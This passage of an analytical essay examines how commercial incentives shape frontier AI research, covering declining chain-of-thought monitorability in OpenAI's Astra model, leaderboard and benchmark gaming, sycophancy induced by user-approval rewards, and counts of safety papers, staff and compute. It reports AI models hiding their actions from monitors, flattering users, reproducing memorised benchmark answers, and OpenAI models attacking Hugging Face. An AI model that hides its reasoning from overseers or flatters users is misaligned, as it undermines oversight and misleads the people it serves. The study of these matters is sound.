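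The findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing, and OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, so Astra's shorter notes don't fully explain the drop.

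OpenAI's researchers deny that the new design is to blame. Pachocki told critics that the company had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* This is plausible because a more capable model can do more of a task without notes and may better understand what a monitor looks for. Someone defending a product would be unlikely to say, as Korbak also did, that he was deeply worried and that monitoring had "no good substitute now".

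Still, OpenAI has an interest in this answer, and outsiders can't check it. The company could train two equally capable versions of a model, one with loops and one without, and compare how easy each is to monitor. If the looped version were no harder to monitor, the scientific explanation would look much stronger.

Even if greater capability caused the decline, OpenAI still chose to release the model. It also added monitoring wherever outside customers let Astra use tools, which it says takes significant computing power, so it does devote some resources to oversight. It has good reason to, because investigators from Redwood Research relied on the notes to reconstruct what happened when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, who led that work, said that not having the notes would have greatly undermined the investigation.

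Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about competitors following OpenAI and going further. If they did, a company that kept its models' reasoning fully legible would have to charge more or earn less than its rivals. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card, its public account of the model's safety testing, that it would not let monitoring degrade beyond a limit but, as Gizmodo points out, did not explain how it would define the limit.

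## Benchmarks and user approval as research targets

Frontier companies judge a new model largely by its benchmark scores and by how much people like its answers. Both measures are informative, but neither captures exactly what customers or the public want from a model. Research aimed at scoring well on them can therefore drift away from usefulness as well as safety.

### Why scores attract research

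A company can get a benchmark score quickly, but it may need months to learn whether a model has improved its customers' work. Scores also put rival models on one scale, which is convenient for launch announcements. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, write that customers rely on scores because they can't assess a model's abilities directly, and that investors fund companies whose models score well. A higher score can therefore bring a company money before anyone has found the model more useful.

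A score of this kind is a proxy, or stand-in, for a goal that is harder to measure. Improving the proxy works well as long as the same changes also serve the goal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

This can happen without cheating. Suppose a company can improve a model's skill at short puzzles, a, and its reliability on long jobs, b. The benchmark score is 0.8a + 0.2b, while the value to customers is 0.4a + 0.6b. The company has the resources to reach any combination where a² + b² is at most 100.

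| | Puzzles | Reliability | Score | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Company maximises the score | 9.7 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Company maximises the value | 5.5 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 7.2 |

A company that optimises for the benchmark score makes its model less reliable but still leaves its customers better off than before. Managers would see higher scores and happier customers, and could easily conclude that the benchmark was a good guide. They wouldn't see the extra 1.9 in value that a different research programme would have produced.

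Dave and colleagues built a much larger simulation on this idea. Its benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than the average customer does, and later give too little weight to safety. They set the customers' needs by hand, so this mismatch is an assumption, not a finding about real customers.

### What influential papers valued before ChatGPT

Researchers were judging work by scores long before companies sold chatbots. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 of the most cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted which qualities each sentence presented as desirable. They also recorded how each paper justified its project,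 whether it mentioned possible harm, and who had employed or funded its authors.

Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the 100 papers. Sixty-eight mentioned no societal need that the work might serve, and another 17 mentioned one without explaining the connection. Only four explained the connection rigorously. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harm, even though the collection included work on face-swapping and on identifying people in images. Identifying the values in a paper involves judgment, and the annotators agreed only moderately by the usual statistical measure. But the gap between the 96 papers that valued performance and the two that mentioned harm is so wide that a different team would be unlikely to overturn it.

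Over the same decade, the share of papers with a corporate author or corporate funding rose from 45 to 79 percent. The two findings together do not establish that companies led researchers to pursue higher benchmark scores.

The counts don't support that. If each period supplied about half of the papers, roughly 38 had no corporate tie. Only four papers in the collection did not mention performance, so at least 34 of those 38 must have mentioned it. By the same reasoning, at least 36 of the 38 did not mention harm. Academics had their own reason to care about scores, since some reviewers would accept a paper only if its new method beat every earlier one.

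VentureBeat's *Study finds that few major AI research papers consider negative impacts* attributes some of the rise in corporate ties to companies hiring academics, who could have brought their habits with them. Birhane and colleagues cite other writers who argue that corporate influence shapes the field, but they don't test the claim. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) leaves the connection between research values and funding to future work.

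It is easier to defend the narrower claim that commercial interests help explain which kinds of performance the field pursued, though not why it pursued performance at all. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15 percent valued needing few resources. Efficiency more often meant being able to build something bigger, which suits companies with a lot of computing power.

This evidence is dated because the newest papers are from 2019, before ChatGPT, and NeurIPS later required authors to write about the broader effects of their work. Evidence about commercial pressure has to come from what companies do when a score can help sell a product.

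### A public ranking and its private tests

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, became the best-known ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, the organisation that runs the ranking, turns the votes into ratings with the same preference formula that RLHF uses. On the Elo scale, also used in chess, a model rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64 percent of their contests, and a model rated 10 points above should win about 51 percent.

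*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies tested several versions of a model privately and published only the rating of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

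Choosing the best of many ratings raises the published figure even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, the company also finds a better model, and that part of the gain is real. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the advantage is luck.

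Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. They also ran a simulation but reported its result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

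LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena puts the true gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. It also points out that the margins of error for the two identical entries overlap, so the difference between them is noise.

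That is correct, but a company that is allowed to publish only the higher rating benefits from this noise. New votes should eventually remove the error, but by then the company may have announced its launch with the inflated rating. A gain of 11 points could be enough to pass a close rival.

Another disagreement, over how much of the ranking's data open models received, comes mostly from different definitions. Singh and colleagues say fully open-source models received only 8.9 percent, while LMArena says open models received 40.9 percent. LMArena also counts models whose developers release the weights but not the rest of what is needed to rebuild them. Singh and colleagues report that these models received 29.7 percent, which brings their total for open models to 38.6 percent. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data.

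Access to that data can help a company train for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it hardly improved on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, so it can't show what would happen in the live ranking. The experiment does show that a developer can greatly improve a model's score on one measure with little improvement elsewhere, but not how much any company has gained this way.

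Meta went further than choosing among candidates by entering a special version of Llama 4, which LMArena, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it also added the publicly available version to the ranking. Meta had done development work on a model whose most visible purpose was to get a good rating.

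Both sides of the wider dispute have a stake in it. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which sells models and competes in the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every result and limit private versions, for instance to three at a time. LMArena instead promised to mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

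### When a company withdraws its own benchmark

OpenAI's treatment of two coding benchmarks is evidence for the opposite view. In 2024 it helped turn an existing test into SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that experts had checked. A model has to change a program so that it passes tests the model can't see. Companies soon reported their SWE-bench Verified results with every major release, and the rapid progress in coding that Stanford HAI describes was measured on this benchmark.

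OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. One hidden test, for example, required a function name that did not appear in the problem, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

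That percentage amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84 percent. The best published score had recently risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, so companies were competing for the last few points below a limit that was partly due to how the tests happened to be written.

A model could get past the ceiling if its training data included the answers. The benchmark's problems come from public code that developers also use for training. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. For one task, Google's model did so when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

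OpenAI then audited the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its 731 public tasks are broken too. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 faulty tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. With about 30 percent of the tasks broken, a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed some of the broken ones, likely in part because some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

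These audits are good evidence that a company will sometimes spend money to discredit a score that made its own products look good. OpenAI also had practical reasons. It uses such tests to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and a score that is too high could mislead it as easily as one that is too low. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a strategic reason, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. These motives are compatible, and here they led to a more accurate measurement.

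The timing is less reassuring, because OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified only after developers had used it for a year and a half and the leading scores were close together. A company has less to lose by abandoning a benchmark that no longer distinguishes its models from competitors'.

OpenAI's proposed remedy is for experts to write new problems and keep them private. When Dave and colleagues simulated keeping a benchmark's contents secret, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction narrowed for most benchmarks but widened for a few. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the answers, but it doesn't ensure that a test measures the right thing. The simulated companies and customers are artificial, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis than a forecast.

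### How approval ratings reward flattery

According to The Decoder, LMArena's operators defend private testing partly by arguing that it helps companies build models people prefer. This is a reasonable defence if what people prefer in the moment is also good for them. Often it will be, because people dislike wrong or confusing answers, but they also tend to like being told that they are right.

OpenAI discovered how much the choice of training reward matters in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company decides how much weight each signal gets.

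The April update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changing the weights in a reward could lead a model to flatter users. Someone describes a quarrel with a friend and asks whether they were right to cut off contact. An honest answer gets 8 from the main signal and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20 percent of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4. The two are equal at about 29 percent. A company that adjusts the weights in small steps may pass that point without noticing, and without anyone deciding that the model should flatter people.

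OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The update did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI then gave the update to a small group of users, whose ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use all seemed positive. It launched the update because of these results, despite the testers' doubts, and within days began to restore the earlier version.

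Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives reason to worry about this situation, in which an easily measured result prevails over one that is hard to measure. OpenAI was already paying researchers to study emotional reliance on its models. This safety research was relevant to the launch, but it wasn't yet part of the approval process, so the company made its decision without it.

The account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake. But in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. The quick reversal is some evidence that extreme flattery is bad for business, though a milder form that nobody complained about would not have had the same effect.

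### An experiment on flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models for this milder form. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that all of these writers did. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. The version of GPT-4o tested was older than the update that OpenAI withdrew, so restoring an earlier version would not have removed the problem.

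The researchers then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read an AI answer that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a modified GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each of them a version instructed to treat their actions as justified or one instructed to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, participants in both experiments answered questions on scales that mostly ran from 1 to 7.

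| Effect of the sycophantic model | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |

People preferred the model that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. The difference in rated quality is modest, at around half a point, but large enough to matter when a company compares average ratings across many users. Training a model toward higher ratings would push it in this direction, and testing it on users would then seem to confirm that the change was an improvement.

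Participants in the two groups were about equally likely to describe their model as objective or fair. This weakens the argument that customers will pay for safety. A customer who mistakes flattery for impartial advice has no reason to look for a more honest product, and may pay more for the flattering one.

The live experiment compared the flattering model with one instructed to disapprove, not with one that weighed both sides. Most people would rather talk to a supporter than to a critic, so the experiment doesn't show how flattery would compare with tactful, balanced advice. A company that managed to train a model to give such advice might lose much less in its ratings. Participants said they would return, but the researchers didn't observe whether they did, or whether they would pay.

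*Science* published a later, peer-reviewed version of the study in March 2026, with a larger sample and the same main finding. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that the models endorsed people's actions 49 percent more often than other humans did, and they base their conclusions on three experiments with 2,405 participants.

### What different sources of revenue would predict

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products. Whether more use means more profit depends on how a company charges.

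Suppose each message costs a company 1 cent to answer, and flattery leads a typical user to send 400 messages a month instead of 300. If the user pays a flat $20 subscription, the company's monthly profit falls from $17 to $16. Flattery raises total profit only if it also keeps people subscribed longer. An increase from 10 months to 11 would be enough, since total profit would then rise from $170 to $176. If the company instead earns 2 cents per message from advertising, its monthly profit rises from $3 to $4 even if nobody stays longer.

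Advertising should therefore create the most direct incentive to hold people's attention. Subscriptions reward whatever makes people renew, which might be flattery or might be advice that turned out well.

Sales to businesses should weaken the incentive to flatter. The employer pays for the model and loses money when it tells a programmer that faulty code is excellent. A business that pays by the amount of text also has a reason to object to needless conversation. But a business that uses the model to run a companion app, or another product that depends on attention, would still give the developer a reason to flatter users. Businesses also often have to choose a model before they have used it much, so they may rely more on benchmarks. A developer that moves from consumers to business customers could therefore put more effort into raising its scores.

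Evidence linking advertising to sycophancy is thin so far. ChatGPT carried no advertising in April 2025, when OpenAI launched an update that flattered its users, so sycophancy can arise without advertising. Sycophancy was also widespread among the 11 models in the 2025 study, which came from companies with rather different businesses, including Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This suggests that training on people's approval matters more than how a company makes money. A researcher's resignation from OpenAI over advertising is evidence that someone inside the company feared its effects, but not that ChatGPT's answers had changed.

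The 2026 version of the sycophancy study reports how often models side with their users, but not how that varies with a company's source of income. A direct test would put the same personal dilemmas to a chatbot's free version, which carries advertising, and its paid version, which does not, before and after the advertising began. If both versions ran on the same model, the company might have little reason to make them behave differently, and the effect of advertising would show only as a change in both over time. Any new model released in the meantime would make that change hard to attribute to advertising. The company could separate the two causes by varying training and advertising independently, since it already runs experiments on small groups of users before a launch.

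## How much research goes to safety: papers, staff and computing power

Companies have commercial reasons to chase benchmark scores and user approval, but they could do that and still spend heavily on safety research. Papers are the easiest measure of how much safety research they do, because companies publish them. Staff and computing power better reflect what a company spends, but companies disclose much less about them.

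### Companies publish a larger share than universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The papers appeared between January 2020 and March 2025 and came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "alignment" and "testing", then had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on what they call safety and reliability.

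| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Other papers on generative AI | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Total | 2,540 | 6,899 |
| Safety share | 15.1% | 11.5% |

The paper labels the second row "All Generative AI", but the figures add up to 9,439 only if that row excludes the safety papers. The shares are therefore about 15 and 11.5 percent, not the 18 and 13 percent that the label implies. Many papers have authors at several institutions, and when Strauss and colleagues credit each institution only for its own authors, the shares are 16 percent for companies and 12 percent for universities.

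Companies publish a larger share of safety papers than universities, the opposite of what one would expect if profit drew research away from safety. The gap is too big to be chance in a collection of this size. These numbers don't fit the simplest version of the claim, in which companies leave safety research to academics, though fifteen percent may still be far too little for society.

The company figure mostly reflects Google DeepMind, which wrote 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers after the adjustment for authorship. Microsoft wrote another 369. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote 126 between them, so either could have doubled or halved its safety research without changing the average much. Strauss and colleagues also added research posts from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the university papers came from a public database, so the company and university figures aren't perfectly comparable.

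Counting papers also understates how much companies influence the field. The companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. The true gap is probably wider, because the data seem to omit most citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper alone has about 13,000 citations, while Strauss and colleagues recorded 17,709 for all of OpenAI's work.

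### Before and after release

Strauss and colleagues are more worried about what kind of safety research companies do. It is mostly alignment or testing and evaluation, and concerns models the company has not yet released. The researchers count making a model helpful and functional as part of alignment, and measuring its performance as part of testing. A paper on using RLHF mainly to make a chatbot more useful could therefore count as safety research, as could a new benchmark for general ability. Human feedback was also the largest category in the count by Delaney and colleagues. Part of the 15 percent is probably research that companies would do for commercial reasons anyway.

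Post-deployment research examines how AI systems behave and affect people once they are in use. Researchers might study whether users become dependent on a chatbot, or whether doctors make more mistakes when a model summarises their notes. Testing before release can't fully answer these questions, because the effects may build up over months and depend on the product built around the model.

To measure this kind of work, Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers for words connected with eight high-stakes areas. They found such words in 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. Dividing their counts by the number of papers each group published shows where the difference comes from:

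| Area | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Effects on behaviour | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

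Relative to their output, companies publish far less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance, but twice as much on accuracy. The accuracy category covers hallucinations (facts that a model invents) and errors in code, both faults that paying customers notice. Without it, the gap would widen to about 3 percent for companies against 5 percent for universities. This breakdown by topic supports the commercial explanation better than the overall comparison of 4 and 6 percent does.

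The search was crude, though. It covered all papers on generative AI, and only 26 percent of those that mentioned medicine and 18 percent of those that mentioned finance counted as safety research. The rest could include a paper about a model that summarises financial news. Several of the universities also have medical schools, so they would publish more medical papers whatever the companies did. Some areas had very few papers. The two groups together published about 22 on "effects on behaviour", which covers sycophancy, persuasion, addictive design and the exploitation of flaws in a reward. None dealt with addiction or with people who form relationships with chatbots.

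Commerce may help explain the neglect even though universities, which have nothing to sell, reach only 6 percent themselves. Universities mostly can't study how people use ChatGPT, because OpenAI holds the conversation logs. Strauss and colleagues point out that such logs could expose a company to lawsuits, which gives it a reason to keep them private. If commercial secrecy lowers the university figure too, comparing companies with universities will underestimate the effect of commerce.

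Strauss and colleagues also offer an explanation that has little to do with profit. Much alignment research grew out of a philosophy that focuses on unlikely but catastrophic outcomes and treats the model itself as the source of danger. Someone who believes a future model might escape human control will study the model before release and may regard misleading medical advice as a lesser problem. They would neglect deployed products even at a company with no investors. Strauss and colleagues think both influences matter, but counting papers can't show how much each contributes.

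### How the definition changes the answer

Researchers have published far more on safety in recent years. One count used a language model to identify safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3 percent in 2026 (about a thousand, even though that year's NeurIPS had not yet taken place).

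Companies did relatively little of this research. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on 107, 74 and 51 of the 2,328 safety papers, or about a tenth of the total at most. The growth in safety research is evidence that safety researchers still work outside industry despite its dominance in building models, but it is poor evidence about how companies divide their own effort.

By topic, interpretability accounts for 657 papers, while control (keeping AI systems safe even if they can't be trusted) has nine and model organisms (models deliberately given flaws so that researchers can study them) has five. Delaney and colleagues found almost no work from companies on control or model organisms. Academics seem to neglect both topics too, at least at conferences, so the lack of a commercial return can't be the whole explanation. Some of this work appears only in reports and blog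 posts, which the count left out.

The conference count gives an overall safety share of 4.2 percent, far below the 11.5 percent that Strauss and colleagues found for the universities they studied. The figures differ partly because the two counts cover different papers and years, and partly because the conference count has separate categories for fairness, truthfulness and general reliability, which Strauss and colleagues count as safety research.

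Safety's share of research depends heavily on how safety is defined. In a hypothetical laboratory with 100 researchers, four study deception and loss of control, three study bias and privacy, eight train models to be more helpful and make fewer factual errors, and 85 do other work. Safety's share is 4 percent by a narrow definition, 7 percent if bias and privacy are included, and 15 percent if the training work is also included. A critic could correctly quote the lowest figure and a company spokesman the highest.

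The right definition depends on its purpose. A measure of how hard companies work to prevent harm should probably include the eight who improve helpfulness and accuracy, because factual errors do hurt people. But the claim about profit concerns research that mostly benefits people outside the company. The work of those eight probably pays for itself, so including them would hide the shortfall that the claim predicts. A better count would record for each project both the harm it might reduce and whether customers would pay for it.

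It can also be hard to decide what an individual paper is about. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to assign each paper to a single category based on its title and abstract. An abstract may describe what the researchers hoped their work would be good for, and Ren and colleagues warned that some researchers present capability work as safety work. A model that reads only the title and abstract is unlikely to spot this.

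### What companies put on their own websites

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to compare the share of each company's research that was about safety. The comparison covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve for each company to see how safety's share had changed.

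The share had risen at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but had clearly fallen at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic owes its reputation for safety mostly to its work around 2023, and that people judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally.

Finke's readers found serious problems with this count. It missed the many safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment site. As more posts appear only there, Anthropic's measured safety share will fall even if its researchers do as much safety work as before. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its frontier-model research than it is. Finke acknowledged that a post on a company's front page and an entry in an index of papers are quite different, and that Anthropic's product teams may simply have started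 publishing more.

One reader objected that published work can't answer the question, because companies publish so little of their research on making frontier models more capable. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after a delay of perhaps six months, but the reader replied that frontier companies rarely share them. If that is right, scraping published work more thoroughly wouldn't help much.

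### Why published shares mislead

A company can publish some kinds of research much more readily than others. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory works on 1,000 projects, of which 50, or 5 percent, are about safety. If it publishes 80 percent of its safety work and 10 percent of the rest, it produces 40 safety papers and 95 others. Judging by its papers, safety appears to be about 30 percent of its research.

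In general, if s is the true share of safety work, p the fraction of safety work that the laboratory publishes and q the fraction of other work, then

published share = sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

Only the ratio of p to q matters. One can also run the calculation backwards and ask what true share might lie behind the 15.1 percent that Strauss and colleagues found for companies:

| How likely a company is to publish safety work, compared with other work | True safety share |
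|---|---|
| Half as likely | 26% |
| Equally likely | 15% |
| 1.4 times as likely | 11% |
| Twice as likely | 8% |
| Four times as likely | 4% |
| Eight times as likely | 2% |

If universities are equally likely to publish both kinds of work, the companies' lead over them disappears once companies are about 1.4 times as likely to publish safety work as other work. That seems a modest preference, since a safety paper can improve a company's reputation with little commercial harm, while a paper on a better training method helps competitors. The result that counts against the claim could therefore be due entirely to what companies choose to publish.

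But the bias could run the other way for some topics. A company that found its chatbot was making some users more isolated would have good legal reasons to keep quiet. Delaney and colleagues also suspected that companies withhold safety methods that make models more capable. Counts of published papers may therefore overrepresent harmless or flattering safety research and miss research that is embarrassing or valuable. Nobody outside a company knows the ratio of p to q, and it probably varies by topic.

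Changes in safety's share of published papers are no more reliable a guide to a laboratory's research than the share itself. If the imaginary laboratory had once published 40 percent of its other work and then cut that to 10 percent, safety's share of its papers would have risen from under 10 percent to 30 percent with no change in the research. This may have happened in a milder form at Google DeepMind, where Strauss and colleagues found that publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024 and suggested competition as one possible cause. The slight rise in safety's share that Finke found there could be partly due to the laboratory publishing fewer papers on other subjects.

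### Staff

Counting staff includes researchers who publish nothing, whom a count of papers would miss. Olson (March 2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. She said investment in safety jobs looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems.

The figures in circulation come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of Olson's column. It reports an estimate that roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent, work full-time on safety. This is weak evidence because it is a second-hand report of a rough estimate, and Mentat criticises the estimate for not defining safety work.

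The breakdown by company is another reason to treat the estimate with caution. About 200 of the 373 safety staff are at OpenAI and two or three are at xAI, which leaves around 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Both companies publish a good deal of safety research, so it would be surprising if together they had fewer safety staff than OpenAI. The estimate may omit some people or be based on definitions that differ between companies.

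Even if 373 is right, 3.4 percent is a share of everyone the companies employ, including lawyers and salespeople. If a fifth of the 11,000 were researchers, the same 373 people would make up 17 percent of research staff. Olson's figure is a fair measure of the companies' overall priorities, but it can't be compared with a share of papers. It also counts only full-time safety staff, so it leaves out an engineer who spends one day a week making a model harder to misuse.

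Job advertisements give a better idea of what companies want more of. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined vacancies at several frontier companies in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of vacancies in sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 percent of the March vacancies at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

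Much of the increase was in technical jobs helping customers use AI, which rose from 5 to 11 percent of vacancies at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. These jobs may draw good engineers away from research, though Denain and Hutcheson have no evidence on that. They also warn against treating vacancies as a count of staff, since one advertisement may lead to ten appointments or none, and a company with an established research department may have little need to advertise research jobs.

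Fast commercial hiring will reduce safety's share of the workforce even if no one leaves the safety teams. A company with 100 safety researchers among 1,000 employees has 10 percent of its staff on safety. If it hires 1,000 people to sell its products, the share falls to 5 percent, although the safety research has not changed. The new revenue might pay for more research. The claim about research needs evidence that safety is falling as a share of researchers, but Denain and Hutcheson did not count safety jobs separately.

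### Computing power

Many kinds of AI research depend as much on computing power as on staff. A safety researcher may need to train or run a large model hundreds of times, which is impossible without enough machines. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he complained that a shortage of computing power had held back his team's research.

Companies used to disclose almost nothing about how they use it. That changed in October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used the filing to break down the company's spending on computing power and infrastructure:

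| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All computing power and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last two rows are estimates. On these figures, Anthropic spent no more than 27 percent of the total on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and at least 66 percent on training, research and its own use of its models. The second share was at least 51 percent a year earlier, so it seems to have risen while revenue grew fourteenfold.

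That doesn't look like a company ruled, as Hinton put it, by short-term profits. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports an operating loss of $693 million for the same six months. Anthropic could have avoided the loss by spending about 12 percent less on training, research and internal use. According to the filing, customers want more computing power than the company has, so Anthropic could probably have sold some of the computing power it used for research.

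The money could still serve profit in the longer term. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI systems take over improving AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks the company plays down the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety, perhaps to sound normal to investors. If he is right, safety research at Anthropic competes more with capability research meant to win future customers than with work for current ones.

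The best available figure for safety's share of research computing power comes from Anthropic, which published an estimate in September 2026 that about 6 percent of its own went to safety. The company based the estimate on a single week, for which its staff labelled the work as well as they could. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites this estimate and uses a similar share, 5 percent, as the starting point for its model of a single company under a regulator.

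If that week was typical, and if everything in the last row of the table counts as research, Anthropic spent about $360 million on computing power for safety research in the first half of 2026. That would be 4 percent of its total spending on computing power, and less than a sixth of what it spent on serving paying customers. But a single week may not be typical, because a large training run could push the share well below its usual level and a big safety experiment could push it above.

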